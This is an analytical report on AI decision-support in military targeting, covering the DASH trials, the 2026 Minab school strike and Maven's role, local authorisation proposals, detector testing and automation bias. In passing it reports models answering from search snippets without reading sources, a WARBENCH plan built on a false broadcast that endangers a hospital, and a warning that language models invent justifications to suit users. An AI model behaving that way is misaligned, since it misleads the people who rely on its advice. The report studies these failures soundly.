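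Models are less reliable when they have to search for information than when they are given the right page. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that search made models 27 to 42 points more accurate at checking claims. But in 3 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the model, they answered from the snippets in the search results without opening any page. Answers were out of date 6.4 percent of the time when a model had read only snippets, and 1.3 percent when it had opened and cited a page.

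In one set of questions, 27 of 33 citations attached to out-of-date answers did not support what the model had written, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers. An analyst would therefore have caught most of the out-of-date answers by opening the cited sources, but none by checking only that a citation was present.

Search can also reproduce the imbalance it is meant to correct. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models drew on less local and less diverse news than ordinary search engines. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) suggests that searches run from the United States may miss information about some countries. It also found a significant difference in how well models represented English and local-language knowledge in five of the eight countries it examined. A staff could reduce this problem by searching in local languages and choosing local sources in advance.

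It is still unknown whether retrieval closes the gap between countries. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran do not break down the gains by region. Afolabi and colleagues recommend retrieval from official tables, because most of the Nigerian figures appear in reports that contain little ordinary prose, but they did not test it. The obvious experiment is to repeat their questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States with search turned on. If all three scores rose above 90 percent, the problem would be largely solved for published facts. If Nigeria's score stayed well below the others, the next step would be to find out whether the search had missed the right tables or the models had misread them.

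Retrieval also depends on the hardware a force can carry, and troops without a reliable connection may have only a small model on a laptop. The three small models tested in WARBENCH met fewer than 40 percent of the legal constraints, and compressing them to run on weaker hardware cut that to between 7.5 and 14.5 percent. A force could load local documents onto the laptop before deployment, but the documents would not make a weak model good at planning.

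### Plans that look complete

A plan can specify a target, an aircraft, a weapon and a time, and still fail because it ignores a local condition. The US Air Force saw this in DASH-2, a two-week trial in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025. Seven teams built software to choose the best available weapon for a given target, then compared crews that used it with crews that didn't.

Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. But not all of the software's plans would have worked. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that relied on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Such a sensor detects heat, and thick cloud can block its view of the target.

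In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the general described the errors as subtle rather than blatant and said that two weeks had not been enough to build in every check. He did not say whether the software that overlooked the cloud used a language model. Any planning tool that leaves out a relevant factor could make the same error. If the software has no entry for cloud, nothing in the plan will show the reader that cloud was left out.

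The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a more positive official account, reporting that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. The two accounts are compatible because people make flawed plans too.

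Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that in DASH-3, a follow-up trial that September, the best software produced workable plans 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people. But the simulation did not fully include weather in any of the 2025 trials. Organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97 percent result is therefore strong evidence that software can handle fuel, timing and routes, but weaker evidence that it can handle the weather in an unfamiliar place.

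A tool that ignores cloud can look much better in one region than in another. Suppose half of its plans use infrared weapons. In a desert where the sky is clear 95 percent of the time, cloud would spoil 2.5 percent of all its plans. In a region where the sky is clear 40 percent of the time, cloud would spoil 30 percent. The software and its training data are the same in both places, and a trial in the desert would barely reveal the fault.

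Such a fault can be even harder to notice in a well-written plan. In WARBENCH's N'Djamena scenario, DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed broadcasting a false warning of a helicopter attack so that the rebels would leave their positions. Its plan had a name for the operation, times for three phases and a section on the law. But the plan also included the fact that the dust storm had grounded the helicopters, and Li and colleagues point out that the rebels would know this too. Snipers were also to shoot at fuel cans on the rebels' vehicles, which could have caused an explosion next to the hospital that was to be protected under the same plan.

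Checking such plans takes time and local knowledge. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If each plan took two minutes to check, even ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the human crews needed to write three. A reviewer who doesn't know that fog fills a valley every morning may approve a plan that depends on seeing through it.

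Some checks don't need a language model. A simple rule can compare each weapon's sensor with the current forecast and reject infrared weapons when thick cloud is expected. The software could also list the local conditions that each plan assumes, with a source and date for each. If the entry for "cloud" or "nearby hospitals" were blank, the reviewer would at least know that nobody had checked it.

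## The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American cruise missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. US target records still listed the building as part of a naval base, and no one at any stage of planning pointed out that it had become a school. The failure began with the outdated record, and nobody has shown that a model misjudged the school because it lacked training data from Iran. But any force that knows little about a region risks missing the same kind of local fact.

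The Pentagon has published no findings. Satellite images, lists of victims and a report by UN investigators are public, but nearly everything known about the databases, the software and the decisions comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation from September, carried by the Los Angeles Times, whose sources include officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

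### From naval base to school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school shared a block with buildings of the naval arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside the base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence separated the two by 2016. The watchtowers near the building were gone, the school had three public entrances, and its walls were blue and pink. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report, dates the dividing wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

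The school was also easy to find online. According to Military Times, Reuters found that it had its own website and was active on social media. On the day of the strike, a social media user who said he was from Minab complained that the authorities had built the school inside the base compound, The Insider reports.

The school still had ties to the Guard. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that the school was one of more than 30 of the same name for families close to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were the children of officers at the base, and others came from the local Baluch minority. The school's ties to the Guard may help explain why an analyst who glanced at the site would see one compound, but they did not make the school a lawful target.

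### The counts of the dead

In April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official death toll from 168 to 156, which includes the unborn child of a pregnant victim. Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian deaths in war, identified at least 157 of the dead by name. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

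The highest figure, 182, comes from Iranian state media. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) gives it as 168 children and 14 teachers. But 168 seems to have been the total for children and adults together. In March, OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026) referred to a reported 168 pupils, teachers and others. The figure of 182 therefore probably counts the 14 teachers twice.

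| Source | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, in The New York Times, March | at least 175 | most |
| Iranian state media, in Aydogan, July | 182 | 168 |
| Minab prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | at least 123 |
| UN mission, September | 157 | 123 |

### How the record stayed wrong

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential targets. Each target has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the school's entry.

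The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that MIDB's automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and that the US Government Accountability Office identified long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

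In 2019 an analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed and wrote a note in an intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the targeting database, so the note never reached the people who built the strike list. Bloomberg describes the note as remarks about modifications to the site, but a US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. A modification such as a new wall would have been a reason to look more closely at the site, but a school should have been taken off the list.

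Analysts also had little reason to recheck the site. The DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, and The New York Times reports that Iran's navy had not been a top priority. So a record can become outdated even for a country that American intelligence has watched for decades, if it concerns a part of its military that few analysts follow.

In the weeks before the war, Central Command received DIA data that still labeled the building as military, and officers there used it to create the strike coordinates. They were supposed to check older data against recent satellite imagery. In March, investigators did not know why nobody had done so, or whether the DIA had newer information.

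The United States had made much the same mistake without modern AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency and instead gave the military the location of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. The air strike killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA's director, George Tenet, later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's staff were "spread thin".

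### Warnings that commanders set aside

Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises a July 2026 CNN report that the Pentagon's targeting systems had warned users about old records. Three people familiar with the decisions said that senior commanders approved some strikes despite warnings that the intelligence needed review. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the school strike.

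If the three are right, a common explanation of the strike is incomplete. The commanders may not have known that the building was a school, but they knew that some of their records were unreliable. Aydogan reports that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. But a warning that a record is old is much less useful than a warning about a particular building. If 700 of 1,000 targets carried the same warning, a commander could not use it to identify the handful that had become schools or clinics.

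Analysts had begun to update the records but did not finish in time. They started with mobile and more dangerous targets and left fixed sites for later. That order makes sense if the main worry is missing a target, since a missile launcher can drive away overnight. But a building's use can change, and if analysts had ranked records by how many civilians an error could kill, old buildings in towns would have come much nearer the top.

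### What Maven did

Central Command planned the strikes with the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform. Its image-recognition models had earlier struggled in Somalia and Ukraine, but they do not seem to have caused this error. Officials told Bloomberg that the site went into Maven with its old label, alongside other potential targets, and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

The Washington Post had reported that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. A former senior defence official told the paper he would be surprised if the site hadn't already been on a target list. Both can be true if people entered the site in the database years earlier and Maven later selected it.

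Maven included Anthropic's Claude, but accounts of Claude's role differ. The New York Times reports that Claude did not directly create targets but helped identify points of interest. Military Times reports that it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications, and The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of the three links Claude to the school's record.

Bloomberg reported that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It could not establish why they expected this. One plausible reason is that Maven combines so many sources in one display that a user could easily assume the software had compared them rather than just placed them side by side.

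Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that its job did not include maintaining the data or finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had failed. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says.

Such a misunderstanding can make several reviews little better than one. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally review a target. The New Indian Express, relaying Bloomberg's findings, reports that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. If five reviewers each had an independent 80 percent chance of spotting a wrong label, all five would miss it only about once in 3,000 cases. If all five read the same record and none looks at a recent picture, they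 will almost certainly all miss it. Adding a sixth reviewer or software that reads the same record would not help.

### A thousand targets and one adviser

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. Staff had approved many of them beforehand, but according to The New Indian Express, the collapse of negotiations left only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets. Planners had also added hundreds of locations in the preceding weeks, though it is unclear whether the school was one of them.

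Maven shortened part of this work from hours to minutes. Officials told Bloomberg that the time saved was in preparing lists of proposed targets, which includes assessing how each one fits the operation's aims. Someone still has to find a recent image and look at it to check whether a former barracks is now a school. When software speeds up the preparation of target lists, more targets reach the people doing these checks.

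Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, told Bloomberg that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. It is not publicly known whether Central Command used it before the Minab strike.

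Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the staff who worked on preventing civilian deaths. About 200 people had done this work, according to Straight Arrow News, and the administration eliminated around 90 percent of it. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, which officials blamed on both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning.

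Suppose a staff has four 12-hour days to check 1,000 targets. A single reviewer would have less than three minutes for each one. Ten reviewers dividing the list could spend about 29 minutes on each, enough to open a recent image and search for the address.

The cuts do not fully explain the failure. Reviews by the civilian-protection team had become routine but were never mandatory, and according to Bloomberg it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school. The Pentagon's no-strike lists, which record protected sites such as schools and hospitals, were also out of date before the cuts. Wes Bryant, who began working at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told the Associated Press that this was well known at the time. The centre was updating the lists when Hegseth cut it. A full team relying on the old lists might still have missed the school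 in 2026, but it would have had a better chance of spotting the school in a recent image.

A faster pace of strikes also leads to more errors even if the error rate stays the same. If one record in 200 is wrong in a way that could kill civilians, a list of 1,000 targets contains five such errors. The Arms Control Association cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. At the same hypothetical rate, that would be more than 65 errors.

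### Who was responsible

In their first explanations, in March, officials told The New York Times that the strike probably resulted from human error rather than new technology. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, drew on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. He blamed those who compile target lists and argued that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because software could have compared old and new satellite images or found the school with a simple internet search.

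That is quite possibly true of software set up for the job. But in the process Albergotti describes, reviewers checked targets in the last day or two and sent them for detailed image comparison only if they noticed an anomaly. A reviewer who trusted the old label would have had little reason to request the comparison that could have disproved it.

Critics of AI targeting put more weight on the people who used the software. Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House warned that human approval could become a "mere formality" if officers rely on the machine's output. Just Security's legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails*, suggested in the spring that a system like Maven could have made the DIA's old label seem better supported by analysis than it was. Bloomberg's later report that staff relied too heavily on Maven makes this more credible, but the report depends on anonymous officials,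 who may have an interest in how the blame is divided.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), the law professor Rebecca Crootof rejects the choice between blaming people and blaming AI. She argues that the Pentagon is answerable because it runs the process by which people and software select targets. It had hired staff and written policies to prevent this kind of mistake, and then abandoned them. Crootof accepts that AI spreads bad data faster and can make users overconfident, but she argues that careful design can reduce most of these risks. She adds that preventing misidentification also has military value, because each mistake uses up resources that could have gone to a real target. A study of more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan.

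Crootof wrote in April, before the reports about bypassed warnings and what staff expected of Maven, but both fit her argument. The Pentagon ran the unconnected databases, set the pace, cut the staff and deployed the software. Palantir's denial also fits her argument. A supplier may have no duty to check its customer's data, but then the customer must make sure its own staff know that nobody else is checking it.

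Blaming the whole institution may mean that no particular person ever has to answer for the strike. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, told a panel in March that a commander would ultimately be held responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer". No public report has named the commander who approved the Minab target.

### The UN finding and the withheld report

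In September 2026, the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, as the law of war requires, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". News reports differ on the offence. EconoTimes quotes the mission as referring to an attack on a civilian object, while Hindustan Times quotes a finding of indiscriminate attacks that covers both Minab and a second strike, on the town of Lamerd. The report is not binding, but it could support later cases in international courts.

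The White House rejected the report. Spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon declined to comment on it. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians.

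Lawyers could disagree with the mission without defending the strike. Just Security concluded from the preliminary findings that the failure to verify broke the law of war, but that a mistake based on an old database would not prove the intent needed for a war crimes prosecution. It thought a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law was more realistic. Human Rights Watch said in March that the findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". CNN's later report that the commanders set aside warnings strengthens the case for recklessness, but does not show that anyone knew children were in the building.

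The Pentagon's inquiry could settle some of this. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a formal investigation had begun after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. The investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that by early July nobody had ordered the broader intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and attributed the delay to the need to examine failures going back years.

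In October, Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* adds that a House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give a committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. The Pentagon could presumably delay that deadline by not declaring the report complete.

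No report was released before the elections, and none was public at the start of December. On 22 November 72news.ru wrote, in a summary of an article in The Atlantic, that the reasons for the strike had still not been made public. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

### Checking targets against public maps

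Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures. The functions could also lead staff to look even less closely at targets that the software has not flagged, because staff wrongly assumed before the strike that Maven checked for stale records, and that assumption is now partly right.

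Some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps, The Decoder reports. A basic version could work in four steps:

1. The software takes a target's coordinates and the date when someone last verified the record.
2. It searches public maps, business listings and no-strike lists for schools, clinics and other protected sites nearby.
3. It searches other intelligence systems for notes about the same location.
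4. If it finds a conflict, it holds the target until a person has examined recent imagery.

The search radius would need to be chosen carefully. The Minab school was less than 100 yards from the naval installation, so a wide radius would also flag the base, while a narrow one could miss a school whose map marker is at the wrong end of the street. The method would probably still have caught this error. Just Security notes that public mapping data showed the site's conversion, and the third step could have found the analyst's note from 2019.

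Checking target records against public maps would work much less well in a region with poor maps. Suppose a force has 1,000 old target records in each of two regions, and ten in each region now describe schools or clinics. If public maps show 90 percent of such places in the first region and 30 percent in the second, the check will find nine in the first and three in the second, missing one and seven respectively. The software could display "no conflict found" for all the missed sites, although that result is much less reliable in the second region.

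The display should mark poorly mapped places as unknown, just as it should valleys with no reports of attacks. If an education ministry lists 40 schools in a district and the map shows 12 of them, the map covers 30 percent. Below a set level of coverage, the software would not count a search that finds nothing as verification, and someone would have to check the site by other means.

Satellite imagery is the obvious alternative, since it doesn't depend on local people putting anything online. But most compounds will change in ten years, so software that flagged every new wall would flag most of the list. It would have to recognise which changes suggest a school, such as the painted walls and sports field in Minab. A village school in another country might be a plain building with a dirt yard, and a model trained on schools like Minab's could easily mistake it for a storehouse. The lack of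 training data described in the earlier cases would then keep the software from catching an outdated record like the one in Minab.

Connecting the military's own databases would help even without a public map, but only where an analyst has already noted something. Regions with sparse maps probably have fewer such notes too. Aid workers, former residents and local-language records could fill some of the gaps, if a force consults them before a war. Their information needs checking as well, since anyone who can edit a public map could label a headquarters as a school.

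Any of these checks can fail in the way CNN's sources described, when a warning is on the screen but the commander is in a hurry. A force could require an officer to name the recent image or report that supports an old target before the software releases it for a strike. That would be too slow for a missile launcher about to move, but a delay of a few hours would usually matter much less for a building that has stood in the same place for more than a decade.

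## A proposal to authorise systems by time, place and context

Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale records, which Palantir says it was never meant to do. A written order stating what a system is for and where it has passed a test would make such misunderstandings less likely. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have proposed something close to this. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco and colleagues, 2024) recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what circumstances their units may use a decision support system, much as they already do with rules of engagement. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) sets out the proposal in more detail.

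### What a unit would have to do

The commander would set criteria for keeping the software in use, and would restrict or withdraw its authorisation when conditions on the ground changed in ways that could affect its performance. A unit's permission to use a detector in a dry valley would not automatically extend to a forested coast. CSET's summary adds that forces should be ready to adjust the software's settings as conditions and their tolerance for risk change.

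The 2025 report compares this with the US Navy's Close-in Weapons System, a gun that defends ships against missiles. The gun can fire by itself, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions and follow a well-known protocol. The conditions are probably easier to write for the gun, because a missile approaching a ship at speed looks much the same in any sea.

Operators would have to qualify through classroom study and practice. Those whose work supports lethal decisions could also sit an examination before their commander qualified them. The whole unit would need regular certification that it could carry out the commander's intent with the system. Because the surroundings keep changing, Probasco and colleagues want these assessments to be frequent, if not continuous. Units would log how well the software worked and share the results with data scientists and testers.

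Each unit would also have an officer responsible for AI, modelled on existing safety officers, who would record software failures and users' mistakes. The 2025 version adds a central repository for these records and suggests publishing some of them. This may be the most useful part of the proposal for a force that changes regions, because if one battalion found that its detector mistook irrigation pumps for mortars, the next battalion could learn this before it arrived.

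The recommendations leave the commander to decide the minimum accuracy, the minimum sample size and how different a place must be before an authorisation lapses. Similar scenery matters more than distance, so an order that named the terrain, season, sensors and task would be more useful than one that named only a country, even though a country is easy to specify.

### Standards set by the Pentagon

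Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, give more of the work to the Pentagon. They make four recommendations:

1. Extend Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, to decision support. Name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI proposes targets or recommends lethal force, have people review every AI-generated target at each stage, keep logs, and require legal reviews of the software.
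2. Pay for more testing, including trials in realistic simulations, and for research on protecting the systems from tampering.
3. Set purchasing standards for reliability and for how easily people can monitor a system.
4. Train operators, commanders and technical staff to recognise the ways these systems fail.

A move to a new region does not trigger anything on this list. A system could meet the purchasing standard in one set of scenarios and then be used in a region unlike any of them. But the memo addresses a weakness in the CSET proposal, which relies heavily on units to police themselves. A commander in a hurry has a reason to renew an authorisation that is about to lapse, and a standard the commander could not waive would make that harder.

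Reviewing every target at every stage would take staff nearly 170 hours if there were 1,000 targets and each went through five two-minute reviews. The memo also asks for readable traces of an AI system's reasoning. Probasco and colleagues warn that language models can invent justifications to suit the user, and that such explanations can make people more willing to accept bad advice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the traces to be faithful, but they don't explain how a buyer would check this.

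### Testing a detector on arrival

Suppose a brigade arrives in a new region with a detector that distinguishes military trucks from civilian ones. Its analysts collect 20 images of local trucks that they have already identified by other means. The detector gets 18 right, or 90 percent.

The true accuracy could be well above or below that. A 95 percent confidence interval gives a range, calculated by a method that captures the true figure in about 95 percent of such tests. With p as the share correct, n as the number of images and z as 1.96, one standard formula is

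interval = [p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

The interval is about 70 to 97 percent for 18 out of 20, and about 83 to 94 percent for 90 out of 100.

If the commander requires the lower end to be at least 80 percent, the first result fails and the second passes. A detector that kept getting 90 percent right would need about 70 images to pass. Until then, the commander could let analysts use it to decide where to look, but not to establish what a vehicle is.

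A test of 20 images would quickly reveal a failure as bad as the Air Force recogniser's, but it can't reliably separate a good detector from a mediocre one. A detector with a true accuracy of 80 percent would score at least 18 out of 20 about 21 percent of the time. If a unit ran three separate tests of 20 images and reported only the best, it would have about a 50 percent chance of reporting such a score. The brigade should therefore fix the number of images and the pass mark before it starts.

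### Choosing the test images

The overall score is a poor measure of performance on rare targets, so the brigade needs separate figures for the share of military trucks found and the share of civilian trucks wrongly flagged. Even if the detector found ten out of ten military trucks, the confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 72 to 100 percent.

Measuring false alarms takes far more images. In the earlier example with ten military trucks among 1,000, the detector needed a false-alarm rate of about 0.08 percent for 92 percent of its alerts to be correct. If a test produces no false alarms at all, the number of civilian vehicles it must contain to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below f is roughly

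n = 3 ÷ f

For a rate of 0.08 percent, that is about 3,750 vehicles. Labelling them one by one would take too long for a unit that has just arrived. The brigade could instead run the detector over a nearby district where it knows there are no military vehicles. Every alert there would be false, so analysts would need only a rough count of the traffic. However, traffic in a quiet district may differ from traffic in a contested one, which makes this shortcut less reliable.

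Local civilian vehicles that resemble military ones, such as ambulances, minibuses and water tankers, need a separate test. Ambulances may be so scarce that a random sample contains none, yet a commander would want to know if the detector labelled two out of 15 as troop carriers. The brigade should report these results separately, because adding many difficult cases to the random sample would distort the overall rate.

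A test in August cannot show how the detector will perform in snow. This is a good reason for the authorisation to expire when the season changes, perhaps at the first snowfall or the start of the rains. Tests on archived satellite images from other seasons could give early warning of poor performance, though they wouldn't show how winter light affects a drone's camera.

The easiest images to collect would probably come from the main road near the base on a clear day, and the detector would probably do better on them than on others. The brigade could avoid this bias by choosing locations and times at random from the whole area before anyone sees the results. Whoever labels the vehicles should not see the detector's answers first. Several frames of the same truck should count as one vehicle.

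### Does the law require such a test?

International humanitarian law requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to avoid, or at least limit, harm to civilians. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, sets out these duties. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

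"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The law does not require certainty, and the standard is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. Article 57 does not mention software or sample sizes, so lawyers can disagree about whether an untested detector may be used for verification at all.

*The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) opposes any reliance on such systems in targeting. Viveros Álvarez, a lawyer then on a UN advisory body on AI, wrote it in a personal capacity on the Red Cross's law blog. Precautions include positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that a target is legitimate. Viveros Álvarez argues that a system built on past patterns lacks the context to judge the circumstances at the time of an attack. For example, if fighters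 misuse one ambulance, the system might treat every ambulance as a target. A local test could reveal this error if fighters had already misused ambulances there, but not if they began the week after the test.

The duty to verify, however, falls on people and covers everything they do before an attack, not just their use of one tool. An officer who used an untested detector to find a truck, then identified it from a recent image and a second source, would not have relied on the detector to verify it. Better software could also serve as a precaution. *Beyond Targeting*, another CSET report (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), cites studies of how AI tools could reduce civilian harm and concludes that the net effect will depend largely on the quality of the systems and of human oversight.

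The argument for using an untested system is much weaker when the system's label is the main reason to think a target is military. A 90 percent score in another region is poor evidence of how accurate the system will be in this one. If the target is a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow, the commander has time to test the system or check the building in some other way. If it is a missile launcher about to fire, the commander may not be able to do either.

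An untested detector can also mislead people when it reports nothing. Commanders must estimate how many civilians an attack might harm, and software that misses people under trees would make that estimate too low. Confirming the identity of the launcher would not correct this, so commanders would need a separate check for people nearby, even if the detector's only official task was to find vehicles.

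Countries that have joined the protocol must also review the legality of new weapons under Article 36. Viveros Álvarez thinks decision support systems should undergo these reviews but doubts that they will be enough. Rosen and Anderson-Samways likewise want the Pentagon to review such software as a "means or method of warfare". If reviewers approve a system before anyone knows where it will be used, they cannot examine how it performs there, so a local authorisation would still be useful after a legal review.

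### What trained operators can be expected to catch

Probasco and colleagues call humans the last line of defence, so their proposal strongly emphasises qualification. The experimental evidence only partly supports this.

The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they made ten identifications, with seven or ten seconds for each and some or all of the aircraft's features obscured.

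In most rounds they then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained.

Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time overall. For AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them more careful.

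These percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they are not rates of automation bias. A person who ignored all advice would have a rate of zero but would also reject a lot of good advice. Horowitz and Kahn did not assign knowledge of AI, so people who knew more about it may have differed in other ways, and a training course might not have the same effect. The participants were members of the public, not military operators.

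Under any certificate scheme, an operator who reads that a system is "certified" might check it less, even if the certificate is for another region. In one study, participants were about 1.7 percentage points more likely to switch to the AI's answer when the description said the AI had been extensively tested, whether or not the answer was right. The effect was small on average but larger among people who already trusted AI.

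People can also trust AI too little. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. But they also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in that setting was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the rest, along with its prediction. The same policy could be disastrous in a new region. It would have left most decisions to the Air Force's recogniser, which was confident but inaccurate.

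Accidents show that military training is not a complete remedy. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that the usual practice of defaulting to the automated settings also contributed. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) studied Army and Navy air defence alongside incidents involving Tesla cars and airliners. They warn that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable people to make obvious errors, and recommend changes to design and procedures as well as training.

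The display could show the local result beside each label, such as "63 of 70 correct in this district, August". A unit could also use Horowitz and Kahn's method by having analysts assess a random sample of images before they see the software's answer. From the records, the commander could see how often the software led analysts to correct a mistake and how often it led them to abandon a right answer, which a general lecture on automation bias would not show.

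### When there is no time to test

A crisis may leave no time for a local test. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes how developers added features to Ukraine's Delta system, which combines battlefield data, while units were using it in combat, with updates arriving in days rather than months. Even Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend putting decision support into command centres during real operations so that engineers can learn from users. However, their examples are supplying ammunition and scheduling air missions, and a badly planned delivery is usually easier to correct than a strike on the wrong truck.

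Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose an enemy fires ten missiles a day, and a detector would help find enough launchers to halve that number. Keeping the detector switched off for three days of testing would let the enemy fire 15 more missiles. A rule that made no allowance for this harm would be hard to defend, and commanders would probably find ways around it.

Giving permission in stages addresses most of this objection. Analysts could use the detector to search for launchers from the first hour, provided they confirmed each one by other means. Meanwhile, the brigade would run its local test and widen the permission if the results were good. A force could also do much of the work in peacetime by collecting and labelling images from places where it might fight. Maven's team retrained its models within days in the field, but only after users had encountered the errors.

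People new to a region make mistakes as well. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. According to Kreps, investigators found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed and that the crew had misread ambiguous signals under stress. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that military planners currently rely on slow, error-prone work with spreadsheets and slides. Holding software to a standard that the staff could not meet might lead to more mistakes.

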